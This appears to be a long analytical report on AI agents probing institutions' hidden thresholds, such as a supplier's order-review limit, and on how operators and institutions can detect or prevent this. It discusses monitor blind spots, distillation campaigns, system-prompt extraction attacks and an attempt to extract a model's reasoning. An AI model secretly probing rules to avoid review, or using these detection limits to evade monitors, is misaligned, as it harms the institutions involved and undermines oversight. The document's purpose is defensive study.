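A more general measure asks how much earlier replies help to predict the next order, once the earlier orders are known. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, review this approach. Write Q for orders and R for replies. The information flowing from replies to orders is

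Σ I(R₁…Rᵢ₋₁ ; Qᵢ | Q₁…Qᵢ₋₁),

where I is the number of bits that the earlier replies supply about order i. In a halving search, each reply decides whether the next order goes up or down. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere, that is one bit for every order after the first, or nine bits over ten orders. For random orders, it is zero.

This flow and the flow from orders to replies add up to all the information the two sequences share, according to a conservation law that Tsur and colleagues attribute to James Massey. In a halving search, all of that information flows from replies to orders, because each order has an even chance of going through and its size doesn't help predict the reply. With random orders, it all flows from orders to replies, since a large order is more likely to go to review. *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (2010) gives the general rule that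 the flow from inputs to outputs equals the total only if there is no feedback.

These flows are hard to measure in practice. A supplier may have only a dozen orders from one customer. Most of the estimators that Tsur and colleagues describe also assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, but a search for θ ends once the agent has found it.

The measure also misses tests that the sender planned in advance. The posts that researchers wrote to study Chinese censorship were all tests, but none depended on what had happened to earlier ones. If an agent sent nine order sizes from a prepared list, its requests wouldn't depend on the replies either.

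### Honest senders also respond to refusals

Requests that change in response to replies are weak evidence of testing, because refusals are supposed to change what people send next. A workshop that urgently wants 7,500 bolts and learns that a clerk must review the order might try 6,250, then 5,625. Orders two to four of the halving search had the same sizes and received the same replies.

Developers also train agents to respond this way and grade them on it. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts it as good recovery when an agent changes the details of a failed call or switches to another tool instead of repeating the same call. *TraceDance* (2026) gives high marks for a small, targeted correction that leaves the valid parts of a request alone, and lower marks for blind guessing. A well-behaved agent will therefore often change one feature at a time after a refusal, as a careful tester would.

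The sender's behaviour after an approval is more informative. Once the supplier confirms 5,625 bolts, the workshop has what it can get quickly and goes back to ordering what it needs. The halving agent orders 5,938, because it inferred from the approval that θ was higher.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) describes a real example from a European bank whose software rated loan applications and automatically rejected those below a cut-off. Loan officers earned bonuses for the loans they arranged, and could change an applicant's data and request a new rating. In one case, an officer entered liabilities of €23,000 and the software rejected the loan. The officer raised the applicant's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950, cut the liabilities to €10,000, and got an approval. The officer then raised the liabilities to €19,000, got another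 rejection, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Over two years, the officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. When the bank tightened its cut-off from a rating of 14 to 11, the extra attempts shifted to applications near the new cut-off. Applications rated 12, which now just missed it, averaged 2.76 attempts, compared with 1.93 for those rated 11.

Berg and colleagues used loan defaults to test whether the officers were correcting honest mistakes or manipulating the data, since this pattern alone didn't show which. Among loans that only just passed the tighter cut-off, 10.11% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.83% of the rest. Defaults were also more common when officers made attempts in quick succession, or reduced an applicant's recorded costs and liabilities, which they could do by omitting items. This is good evidence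 of manipulation across the bank, but it doesn't establish manipulation in most individual cases, since about nine in ten of the suspicious loans did not default within the year.

Hagglers also ask for more after an approval. A shopkeeper who asks a wholesaler for £5,000 of credit, gets it, and then asks for £6,000 may just want more credit. The second request is worth making even if the shopkeeper will forget the answer, so by the counterfactual criterion it need not be a test. An absurdly low opening offer made only to see how the seller reacts would be a test. Both kinds of request can reveal the wholesaler's limit, and the wholesaler may be unable to tell which kind it has received.

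The criteria give different answers for several everyday cases:

| Case | Chosen to learn from the reply? | Sent even if the sender would forget the reply? | What the institution sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting a claim with the missing receipt | No | Yes | One detail changed after a refusal |
| Asking five wholesalers for a quote | Yes | No | One request each |
| Asking for more credit after each approval | Sometimes | Usually | Requests that close in on a limit |
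| Repeating an order after a timeout | No | Yes | The same order twice |
| Running a declared experiment | Yes | No | Possibly no dependence on replies |

Resubmission is common. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts about 9.1 million app submissions reviewed in one year, 2.1 million rejected, and 387,087 approved after a rejection. Developers may submit an app several times before it passes. Each resubmission depends on an earlier reply, but a developer who only wants the app in the store would send the corrected version even if they would later forget Apple's answer to it. Apple (2026) attributes a surge in submissions to AI development tools.

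Price shopping is the opposite case. A quote is useless to a buyer who can't remember it when choosing a wholesaler, so requesting one meets both the purpose and the counterfactual criteria. Wholesalers expect such requests, and nobody objects to them.

Software often repeats a request because the first reply never arrived. Well-designed systems attach an idempotency key, a label that lets the recipient recognise the repeat and carry out the order only once. A repeated key is a good sign of an innocent retry, but a new key doesn't prove that the request was a test. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when it was also offered a second key with the misleading label "Candidate recovery key". With a neutral label, it reused the correct key in 39. An agent that confuses the keys can therefore send a retry that looks like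 a separate order.

In a declared experiment, the sender states the purpose in advance. *Look Before You Leap* describes an agent with a separate exploration phase, in which it has no task and may take only a fixed number of steps. An operator can see from the log which actions were exploration, but a supplier would know only if the operator told it.

### One account in 10,000

Even a good pattern detector will mostly flag innocent customers if few customers probe. Suppose a supplier has a million accounts, 100 of which are probing. A detector that catches 90% of the probers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 probers and about 10,000 innocent customers.

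| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 100 | 90 |
| Not probing | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged accounts, about 0.9%, are probing, so a clerk would have to check about 112 flagged accounts on average to find one prober. For half the flagged accounts to be probing, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 innocent accounts.

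The halving pattern seems to meet that standard. If innocent accounts produced it only once in 32,768 cases, about 31 of them would trigger an alarm, and about 75% of all alarms would be correct. With the looser check, which random orders pass once in 79 cases, only about 0.7% would be correct. The 75% figure assumes that customers' orders are independent and evenly spread, but an honest customer can easily break that assumption, as the urgent workshop did.

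The result also depends on how common probing is. If 1 account in 100 were probing, about 48% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the share for AI agents, so a supplier can't tell from the detector's error rates alone how far to trust an alarm.

### Which criterion suits which observer

The counterfactual criterion suits the operator, who can restore the agent to its state before the request, rerun it, and compare what it does when it expects to remember the reply with what it does when it doesn't. This works even if the agent gives no reasons for its requests, or misleading ones. If the operator told the agent to probe, it doesn't need this experiment to know the purpose.

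The institution has to rely on patterns, and it should treat a match as a reason to look more closely. Losing money on small orders, as Clark-Joseph's traders did, is harder to explain innocently than cutting an order after a refusal. A lender, or any other institution that later learns how its decisions turned out, can also check whether a suspicious pattern goes with worse outcomes.

Purpose matters most to courts and regulators, who have to assign blame, but they may end up relying on patterns too. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law forbids splitting up transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", as quoted in Federal Tax Crimes' *TIGTA Report on Civil Seizures for Structuring* (2017). TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US tax agency, examined how investigators enforced this rule and found that they "primarily relied on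 the pattern of banking transactions" to establish a violation, as quoted by Freeman Law.

The money came from a legal source in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where TIGTA could trace it, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. The rule against structuring applies to legal money too, so the people involved may still have broken it. But under the IRS's own procedures, the seizures were meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and a pattern of deposits just under $10,000 doesn't show where the money came from or why someone kept the deposits small.

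With an AI agent, an investigator could also ask the operator to rerun it from just before a suspicious order. That is possible only if the operator has kept the agent's memory and settings from that time and can still run the same version of the model.

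## Who could detect the probing, and from what records?

The operator has the best chance of detecting probing, because it can read the agent's memory, rerun its decisions and compare each order with what the factory needed. The institution has more reason to look but much less evidence. Companies have detected large, repetitive campaigns among the requests they receive, but ten test orders are much harder to find among the orders of thousands of customers.

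### Judging a request by the ones before it

A supplier that examines each order separately can't recognise a halving search, because every order in it is a normal purchase. Stateful detection means examining each request together with earlier ones. Security researchers have used it to protect image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a picture may send it up to tens of thousands of slightly altered copies to learn where the label changes. Stateful detection can reveal this attack because the copies are so similar.

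Innocent users also send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second check to tell these users from attackers. After grouping similar queries, their detector looks at the classifier's confidence that each picture in the group has the label it gave the first one. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier replies, so these confidence values tend to shift steadily over time, while those for camera frames should not.

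Lee and colleagues compared their detector with Blacklight, which relies on similarity alone. The figures below are averages over five kinds of attack on the harder of two picture collections.

| Detector | Attack queries caught | Innocent queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Two-step detector | 100% | 6% |

In this experiment the researchers shuffled the camera frames, which would have removed any natural trend. They also tested successive frames, and the two-step detector flagged none of those sequences.

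A bank whose software scores loan applications could run the same check on its own scores. But honest customers' requests can also have trends. A growing factory orders more bolts every month, so a score based on order size would rise steadily without any testing. The check also needs at least 15 similar queries, so it would miss a halving search for the bolt supplier's limit, which ends after ten orders.

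Another detector protects system prompts, which are closer to a hidden decision rule. These are confidential instructions that developers often give a chatbot, and some users try to extract them through a series of harmless-looking questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) link each question in a session to the most similar earlier one and train a model to recognise the networks of links that extraction produces. This is difficult because innocent users also rephrase questions and ask for rewrites.

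Nayan and colleagues' detector caught 91% to 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most about 3.4% of innocent ones. If probing is rare, even that rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections. The detector works within a single session, and the researchers exclude attacks in which several accounts work together.

### Innocent users also act in concert

The most thorough study of attacks from many accounts is about distillation, which means training a smaller AI model on a larger one's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but some companies have used thousands of fake accounts to distil a competitor's. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines whether the competitor could detect this from the queries alone, if no payment or network data connected the accounts.

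Coordinated probing is hard to detect because ordinary users also behave alike. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send near-identical requests from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordinated groups will therefore find an innocent one every week. Khilar shows that a monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week.

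One of Khilar's results limits what any monitor can do when the two look exactly alike. Let α be the share of innocent weeks in which the company accepts a false alarm, and π the share of innocent weeks in which some innocent group behaves just like the campaign. The chance of detecting the campaign in a given week is then at most

α/π.

Suppose the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 1% of innocent weeks (α), and 20% of innocent weeks contain the lookalike group (π). In 100 innocent weeks, that allows one false alarm, and the group appears in 20 of them. Even if the false alarm always falls in one of those 20 weeks, the monitor responds to the group only 5% of the time. It can't respond more often to a campaign that looks the same. Better analysis of the queries wouldn't help, so the company would have to accept more false alarms or find another kind of evidence.

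If the campaign differs even slightly from innocent traffic, the company can detect it eventually by adding up evidence over many weeks. Khilar gives the average wait under the best possible test as about

ln(1/α)/D

weeks, where D measures how different the monitor's weekly results are with and without a campaign. Suppose the monitor gives a weak warning in 10% of innocent weeks and 30% of weeks with a campaign. Then

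D = 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154.

With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.61, so the wait is about 30 weeks. If the warning appears in only 20% of campaign weeks, D falls to 0.044 and the wait rises to about 104 weeks. The formula assumes that the campaign continues throughout the wait and that weekly results are independent.

### What a joint monitor caught

Khilar also built a monitor and tested it on a public log of real chatbot conversations. The monitor summarises what each account asked about and compares this with normal traffic over the previous four weeks. It looks for a group of accounts whose interests have shifted in the same direction, and raises an alarm if the group stands out more than almost all the groups it found in past weeks.

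Khilar added simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 per account, no more than a typical user sent. Khilar developed the monitor on one part of the log, then tested it unchanged on 17 later weeks.

Monitors that examined each account separately caught almost nothing. Three versions of the joint monitor caught simple campaigns, which asked questions from a single mathematics collection, in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. They were less reliable against campaigns designed to resemble ordinary use, and missed some of these completely. But when Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would have collected, answers from the campaigns that escaped all three versions improved the model at most 42% as much as answers from a detectable campaign.

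An alarm gives a reviewer a good place to start. In the development tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts that one version flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts.

The same version also raised alarms about innocent projects. When a simulated customer ran a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for distillation. It detects that several accounts have moved to the same subject, but it can't identify the reason.

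The monitor's most serious limit is the share of accounts that must be involved for it to detect a campaign. In the main tests, the campaign's accounts made up 14% to 50% of those the monitor examined. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no version that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the target. A campaign of 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would make up only 0.05%.

In tests with larger groups, the campaign's accounts still stood out collectively, but the monitor no longer picked out the right ones. Other evidence can help if it identifies some of the accounts. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts to start from, it found 96% to 100% of the total. That result is optimistic because the monitor also had the campaign's size and used thresholds that a real company couldn't have set in advance.

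### How Anthropic linked accounts in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied heavily on such evidence. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described three Chinese AI companies that had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Accounts linked to one of them, DeepSeek, shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic used technical data attached to the requests to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek.

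The content of the queries was also evidence. A single request for careful data analysis looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Timing provided further evidence about another company, MiniMax, which redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

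The September report also contains a clear case of deliberate probing. An AI company that Anthropic doesn't name sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its internal reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped most of the requests. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Anthropic doesn't mention whether people or an AI agent designed the test.

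Banning individual accounts had limited effect. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. It also uses software trained to recognise extraction attempts, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

These reports show that a company can detect very large campaigns, but they don't show how many campaigns it misses. Anthropic may have missed smaller ones, and it doesn't publish a false-alarm rate for its detectors.

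### From chat queries to orders and filings

Khilar's two limits also apply to suppliers and public offices, because the limits depend only on how closely probing resembles innocent behaviour. Incidental learning is the extreme case, because no analysis of a supplier's order records can show whether an agent placing ordinary orders is also learning from them.

The waiting time is an even bigger problem for a supplier than for an AI company. A company distilling a model keeps sending queries, so evidence against it accumulates. But a supplier that needs 30 weeks of evidence to detect a halving search will probably never get enough if the search ends after ten.

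Khilar's advice on setting alarm thresholds also applies here. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using data from early weeks, later raised false alarms in 12% of innocent weeks, when the target was 1%. Khilar succeeded by comparing each week with whole past weeks, including all the ways innocent users had acted alike. A grants office would need the same kind of comparison because a new subsidy can bring in dozens of similar claims at once, and one consultant may prepare claims for 40 charities from the same template.

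The detection rates for Khilar's monitor don't apply to a bolt supplier. The monitor skipped accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which would exclude most of the supplier's customers. It also compared queries by subject, whereas bolt orders differ mainly in quantity.

Institutions usually know more about their customers than AI companies know about theirs, such as a legal name, delivery address and bank account. This makes it easier for institutions to connect two accounts that belong to the same buyer.

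A supplier also knows its own threshold. Lee and colleagues describe an existing detector that flags accounts with many queries near the boundary between two labels. The bolt supplier could look for customers whose orders cluster around 6,200 units, and a bank could look for applicants who repeatedly fall close to its cut-off. This narrows the search, but it would also flag honest customers whose needs are close to the limit.

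### When each institution sees a fragment

Probing can involve several institutions, none of which has enough records to recognise it. On September 8, three US agencies said that six Chinese AI companies had extracted answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Each of the four American developers could examine only the queries sent to its own models.

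Information from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms helped Anthropic attribute some of the campaigns in its February report. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the US government planned to give American AI companies intelligence on the tactics behind these campaigns.

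Suppliers could face the same problem. Suppose a furniture maker buys from four bolt suppliers that use the same order software with the same limit. If its agent splits ten test orders among them, each supplier might receive only two or three, which would show no pattern. Only the suppliers' combined records would show the orders closing in on the limit of 6,200 units.

Combining records doesn't necessarily make probing easier to find, because it also adds every other customer's orders. The suppliers would need something that connects the furniture maker's four accounts, such as a company registration number. They might also be unwilling to show their sales to competitors. They could instead share details only of accounts that one supplier already suspects, which is closer to what the AI companies do.

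The company that provides an agent's underlying model may also hold useful records. Anthropic said in its September report that an app studio using Claude had designed its dating apps to mislead reviewers at Apple's and Google's app stores. The evidence included the studio's developer documentation, which an app reviewer wouldn't normally see. Anthropic passed the details to Apple and Google.

### What the operator can see

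An operator can start by comparing the agent's orders with the factory's actual needs, which no supplier has on record. If the production plan called for 4,800 bolts and the agent ordered 5,500, a discount or a standard pack size might explain the extra 700. But if the agent repeatedly orders extra without explanation, and the totals fall between the largest order the supplier has confirmed immediately and the smallest it has reviewed, the agent is probably testing what size triggers a review.

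An operator could also check the agent's memory. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that keeps a ledger of the hidden rules it has discovered. Each entry records an action, the conditions under which the rule applies, the resulting change and the evidence. An operator could find the supplier's limit in such a ledger. Other agents leave records that are harder to read, such as the dense shorthand that GPT-6 Astra used in ARC-AGI-3's games.

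The operator also needs a complete log of what the agent did. A common safeguard against tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, points out that a chain can lose its newest entries and still pass every check. He tested a system that avoids this by recording each permission before the agent receives it. In 70 runs with deliberately caused failures and almost 156,000 requests, the log contained every decision the system returned. With a faster but less strict database setting, five runs lost a total of seven decisions, and every chain still passed its checks.

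Even a complete log of this kind can mislead an investigator. It lists permissions, and Shaw found thousands that reached the agent too late or not at all, so a logged order of 5,500 bolts may never have gone out. Shaw's entries contain the agent's request and the reasons for allowing it, but not the supplier's answer. To investigate probing, an operator would also have to record that answer and when it arrived, since a delay can reveal the threshold.

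An agent's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable record of why it acted, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

An operator may also prefer not to look for probing. The furniture maker benefits if its agent learns how to avoid a three-day review, while the supplier is harmed. The operator has the best records, but it may have the least reason to check them unless a contract or regulator requires it.

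### Replaying an order with the reply hidden

If an order looks suspicious, the operator can apply the counterfactual criterion by rerunning the agent from just before the order. In half the runs, the operator tells the agent that it will still have the supplier's reply when it places the next order, and in the other half that it won't.

A handful of runs is rarely enough to show that an agent orders differently when it expects to keep the reply. Suppose it orders 5,500 instead of 4,800 in three of five runs when it expects to keep the reply, and in one of five when it doesn't. If this expectation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. With 12 of 20 runs against four of 20, the probability falls to about 1%. Running a single decision 40 times costs little compared with placing 40 real orders.

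The agent might not believe that it will lose the reply, or it might recognise the replay as a test and order more cautiously in both halves. Finding no difference between the halves is therefore weaker evidence than finding a clear one, which shows that the prospect of remembering the reply influenced the order.

### Limits on memory and resubmission

Operators can also prevent some probing, for example by limiting how often an agent may change and resubmit a request. If the furniture maker's agent may place an order and resubmit it twice, it gets at most three replies. If each reply halves the range, three replies narrow it from 10,000 units to 1,250.

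That protects the supplier only if the agent also forgets the replies between tasks. An agent with persistent memory could continue the search the following month and finish in four tasks. Counting resubmissions to each institution over a year would make the limit stricter, but would interfere more with honest work. If a charity's claim is returned for a signature, then a hotel quote, then a receipt, it needs three resubmissions, so a limit of two would require a person to step in.

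Another option is to erase refusals from the agent's memory, but this can lead to more testing. It seems attractive because the agent keeps useful information about what works and loses what it learned from being refused. In the lamp wholesaler's example, suppose the limit is 100 rather than 200 and the shop's agent will place ten orders. An agent with normal memory asks for 200 once, is refused, and asks for 100 from then on, earning 880 in total.

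If the operator erases each refusal and the agent doesn't allow for this, the second order looks the same to the agent as the first. It asks for 200 again, and keeps doing so until the last order, when there are no later orders for a test to benefit. The wholesaler has to handle and refuse nine tests instead of one, and the agent loses 80 overall.

If the operator erases all replies and the agent knows this, the agent has no reason to test. But the agent also forgets useful details, such as which supplier delivers late or which form a grants office prefers. Erasing replies can also fail if the agent can keep notes elsewhere, as the agents that wrote to an abandoned German wiki did.

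### Testing on a copy

An operator can also let an agent experiment in a simulated copy of the institution, where nobody has to process its requests. Gao and colleagues do this with simulated office systems in which actions can have hidden effects. For example, reassigning a piece of equipment may also change its priority, and company policy may then forbid a later transfer. When something unexpected happens, their system guesses which hidden rule caused it, tests the guess in a fresh copy of the environment, and adds the rule to its ledger only if the results support it.

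On a benchmark of office tasks, agents using this system completed 5 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks without breaking policy than agents using the best competing method for learning from experience. Learning hidden rules can therefore make an agent safer by keeping it from breaking policies by accident.

The method works because the copy contains the same hidden rules as the original. An operator can make such a copy of its own software, but not of a supplier whose limit it doesn't know. If the operator builds a simulated supplier and guesses a limit of 5,000 units, the agent will find a limit of 5,000. The agent can still practise filling in forms and handling refusals in the simulation, but it can learn the real limit only from the supplier.

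The operator therefore also has to control what the agent sends to the real supplier. Gao and colleagues do this with a program that checks every proposed action against written policy before it takes effect, and can block the action or ask for more evidence. A furniture maker could add a rule that each order must match the production plan, allowing for pack sizes and approved discounts. An order for 5,500 bolts when the factory needs 4,800 would then need a person's approval before the agent could send it.

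## What can an institution do about it, and at what cost?

An institution can make its decision rule harder to learn, or it can tell applicants enough about the rule that they have no reason to test it. An agent can find a single threshold in ten orders, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Secrecy works better for a rule that combines many signs of fraud. Both approaches have drawbacks for honest applicants, and the law sometimes requires an institution to explain its decisions whichever approach it prefers.

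### Fees, delays and limits

A flat fee on every order does little to stop an agent that tests with orders it would place anyway. The lamp shop's agent places the same number of orders whether or not it tests the wholesaler's limit, so it pays the same total in fees. A charge for refused orders would deter the agent only if it were very large. By the earlier formula for when testing is profitable, a refusal would have to cost an agent that expects to place 50 orders at least 4,900, or 49 times what a safe order earns. A new customer who innocently asked for 200 lamps would lose the same amount.

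Delaying every response equally can hide a threshold completely. If the bolt supplier took three days to confirm every order, not only those above θ, an agent would learn nothing about θ from the wait, but customers with small orders would wait three days too.

Limits on resubmission slow an agent's probing but also penalise applicants who are correcting mistakes. A grants office could reduce this problem by counting only resubmissions that change an amount or a date, not those that add a document it asked for. It would also have to recognise when one sender uses several accounts.

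An institution can also refuse to deal with agents at all, as some US banks have begun to do, but this turns away customers who use an agent for ordinary business.

### What a refusal gives away

A tester learns less from a vague refusal, but an honest applicant is also left unsure what to fix. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off for guardrails, which are programs that check each action an AI agent proposes and can block it. It assumed that an attacker could read the message that follows a blocked action.

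In one example, a tenant asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has altered the notice to redirect the money. A fixed refusal stops the payment, but the agent also abandons the rent change. If the message states the rule for accepting a new recipient, it helps the agent, but the attacker also learns what evidence to fake. The safest message says that the tenant's request covers the amount and not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of any condition that a false claim would satisfy.

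Man and colleagues trained a guardrail to write such messages by running it against an attacker that read them all. After each round, the guardrail's written guidance was updated based on which messages had helped the attacker and which had helped honest tasks. The figures below come from one pairing of agent and guardrail.

| Message after a blocked action | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack |
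|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, before training | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Before training, the guardrail's explanations helped attackers much more than honest users, even though its instructions already prohibited revealing how it detected attacks. Training removed most of that disadvantage. It also changed which actions the guardrail blocked, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the explanations.

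A separate comparison, using another guardrail model, isolated the effect of the messages in attempts where the guardrail had blocked at least one action. When the guardrail's decisions were trained but its message was fixed, agents still finished the honest task in 58.1% of these attempts. When its messages were trained too, agents finished the task in 79.2%, and the attacker's success rate stayed at about 22%. Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

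The result suggests that an office should explain what is wrong with a request without explaining what would have avoided the check. For example, if the office tells a charity "The hotel receipt is missing", the charity can respond only by sending a receipt, whereas "We require receipts above £200" also shows it how to avoid needing one. But the guardrail had a protected record of what the user had really asked for, which a grants office lacks. The same sender may also be both an honest applicant and a tester, in which case the office can't help the applicant without helping the tester.

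### Deciding by chance

An institution with two usable rules can switch between them at random, so that no single rule explains all its decisions. Vorobeychik and Li worked out when this is worthwhile, given that outsiders can usually copy a rule that an institution learned from data.

Suppose a grants office has two programs for screening claims. Program A is wrong on 8% of claims and program B on 5%, and they disagree on 10%. If the office uses A with probability p, its own error rate is

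0.08p + 0.05(1 − p).

An outsider's best copy imitates the program the office uses more often. As long as that program is B, the copy is wrong only when the office uses A and the two programs disagree, which happens in a fraction 0.10p of cases.

The office wants few errors of its own and many errors in the copy. It gives weight β to misleading the outsider and weight 1 − β to its own accuracy. Using A more often then brings a gain of 0.10β and a loss of 0.03(1 − β) per unit of p. Both grow in proportion to p, so if A is worth using at all, it is worth using half the time. Beyond half, the outsider would imitate A instead, and using A even more often would increase the office's own errors while reducing those in the copy.

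This is Vorobeychik and Li's Theorem 3.1. The office should randomise evenly if

Δβ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂),

where Δ is the share of cases on which the rules disagree, ε₁ is the error rate of the worse rule and ε₂ that of the better one. If the left side is smaller, the office should use only the better rule. In the example, the condition is 0.10β > 0.03(1 − β), so β has to be above about 0.23. If the programs disagreed on only 4% of claims, β would have to be above 0.43.

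Across 10,000 claims, randomising evenly would raise the office's wrong decisions from 500 to 650. In return, the outsider's copy would be wrong on about 500 claims instead of almost none. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight the office should give to misleading the outsider.

Randomising gives little protection against an agent that needs just one claim to get through. Suppose the agent has found an improper claim that passes one of the programs. The office uses that program half the time, and the other program has a 90% chance of passing the claim too, so the claim succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%. Randomising evenly is still the office's best choice in this model, but two accurate programs agree too often for it to help much. Vorobeychik and Li find that when attacks are broad rather than aimed at a particular case, the office should usually use the better program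 alone.

Choosing a program at random also treats applicants unequally. In the example, the results of 1,000 claims in 10,000 would depend on which program the office used. Refused applicants would also have a reason to resubmit the same claim, since a claim that only one program accepts has a 50% chance of being accepted on the first attempt and a 75% chance over two. To prevent this, the office would have to check every resubmission with the program it first used for that claim.

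The bolt supplier could also review one in 20 of the orders below θ, chosen at random. An agent could still find θ, but knowing it would be less useful because small orders might be reviewed too. If the supplier receives 1,000 small orders a month, clerks would have 50 more to check, and 50 customers, most of them honest, would wait three days.

### Publishing the rule

If the supplier stated its limit of 6,200 units in its terms, no agent would need to order 5,500 bolts instead of 4,800 to find it. Whether the supplier can safely do this depends on what customers would do with the number.

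Some rules work just as well when everyone knows them. If a town publishes its limit on roof height, applicants will design lower roofs, which is what the town wants. A fraud check, by contrast, relies on signs such as a new delivery address or a rushed order, and a fraudster can avoid these signs and still commit fraud. Publishing the signs would give every fraudster information that each now has to find by testing. Even imperfect secrecy helps, because some fraudsters will give up or get caught while testing, and the institution can change the rule in the meantime.

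But secrecy makes honest customers run tests to learn what the institution could simply tell them. If 200 customers each ran the ten-order halving search, with four orders going to review each time, the supplier would handle 2,000 test orders and 800 reviews to keep one number secret. Secrecy also favours applicants who deal with an institution often. A consultant who files claims for 40 charities can learn once how an office handles claims and use that knowledge for every client, while a charity that applies once a year learns only by having its own claims returned.

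The case for keeping a rule secret is therefore strongest when the rule uses many features and relies on signs that are easy to fake. It is weakest when the rule is a single threshold, because a persistent agent will find the threshold anyway.

An institution can also publish its rule and set the threshold higher to allow for some manipulation. Suppose a grants office wants to fund projects that deserve at least 60 points. Applicants can polish their applications to raise their apparent score, at £100 a point, and the grant is worth £500 to them. If the office sets the pass mark at 65, an applicant whose project deserves 60 can reach it for £500, which the grant just covers, while one whose project deserves 59 would have to spend £600. The office funds the right projects, but good applicants waste money on polish, and those who don't polish may be turned down.

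*Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) extends this reasoning to an institution that applies two tests and must never pass an unqualified applicant. Randomizing the order of the tests makes it harder for applicants to adjust their figures between them, but this blocks qualified applicants too. Qiu and Shan prove that the institution does at least as well with a known, fixed order and stricter tests.

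Letting applicants communicate first improves the result further. The institution can then offer two procedures that each exclude everyone unqualified and together admit everyone qualified. Applicants choose the one that suits them, so they don't need trial submissions to find out which would work.

These results assume that the institution knows what manipulation costs, but AI agents could lower that cost quickly. If the cost of polishing drops to £50 a point in the grants example, a project that deserves only 55 can reach the pass mark of 65.

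Qiu and Shan also describe how some European banks exploited a published reporting schedule. The banks temporarily reduced their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter to improve a ratio they had to report then. The European Central Bank responded by raising its requirements for selected banks.

### Letting applicants ask

An institution can give applicants a way to ask questions, so they don't have to use real requests as tests. US mortgage lenders already do this. *Comment for 1002.9*, official guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that a lender may tell consumers, before they apply, what loan amount and rate they could qualify for. If the lender tells a consumer that it would refuse, that counts as refusing an application, and the lender must follow the rules on refusals.

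An agent can still search for a limit through an inquiry desk. The furniture maker's agent could ask about ten order sizes as easily as it could order them, and asking would be cheaper. But the supplier wouldn't have to pack and ship anything, and it would know that it was answering questions. The supplier could also end the search by giving the limit in its first answer.

An advance ruling is a binding answer about a specific plan, given before the applicant commits to it. Before paying for full drawings, a house designer might ask the planning office whether a roof 7.2 metres high would be approved. The office can charge for each ruling and require a real site and owner, which limits how many variations an agent can try. But the office needs staff to write the rulings, and an agent can learn as much about the rule from a negative ruling as from a refused application.

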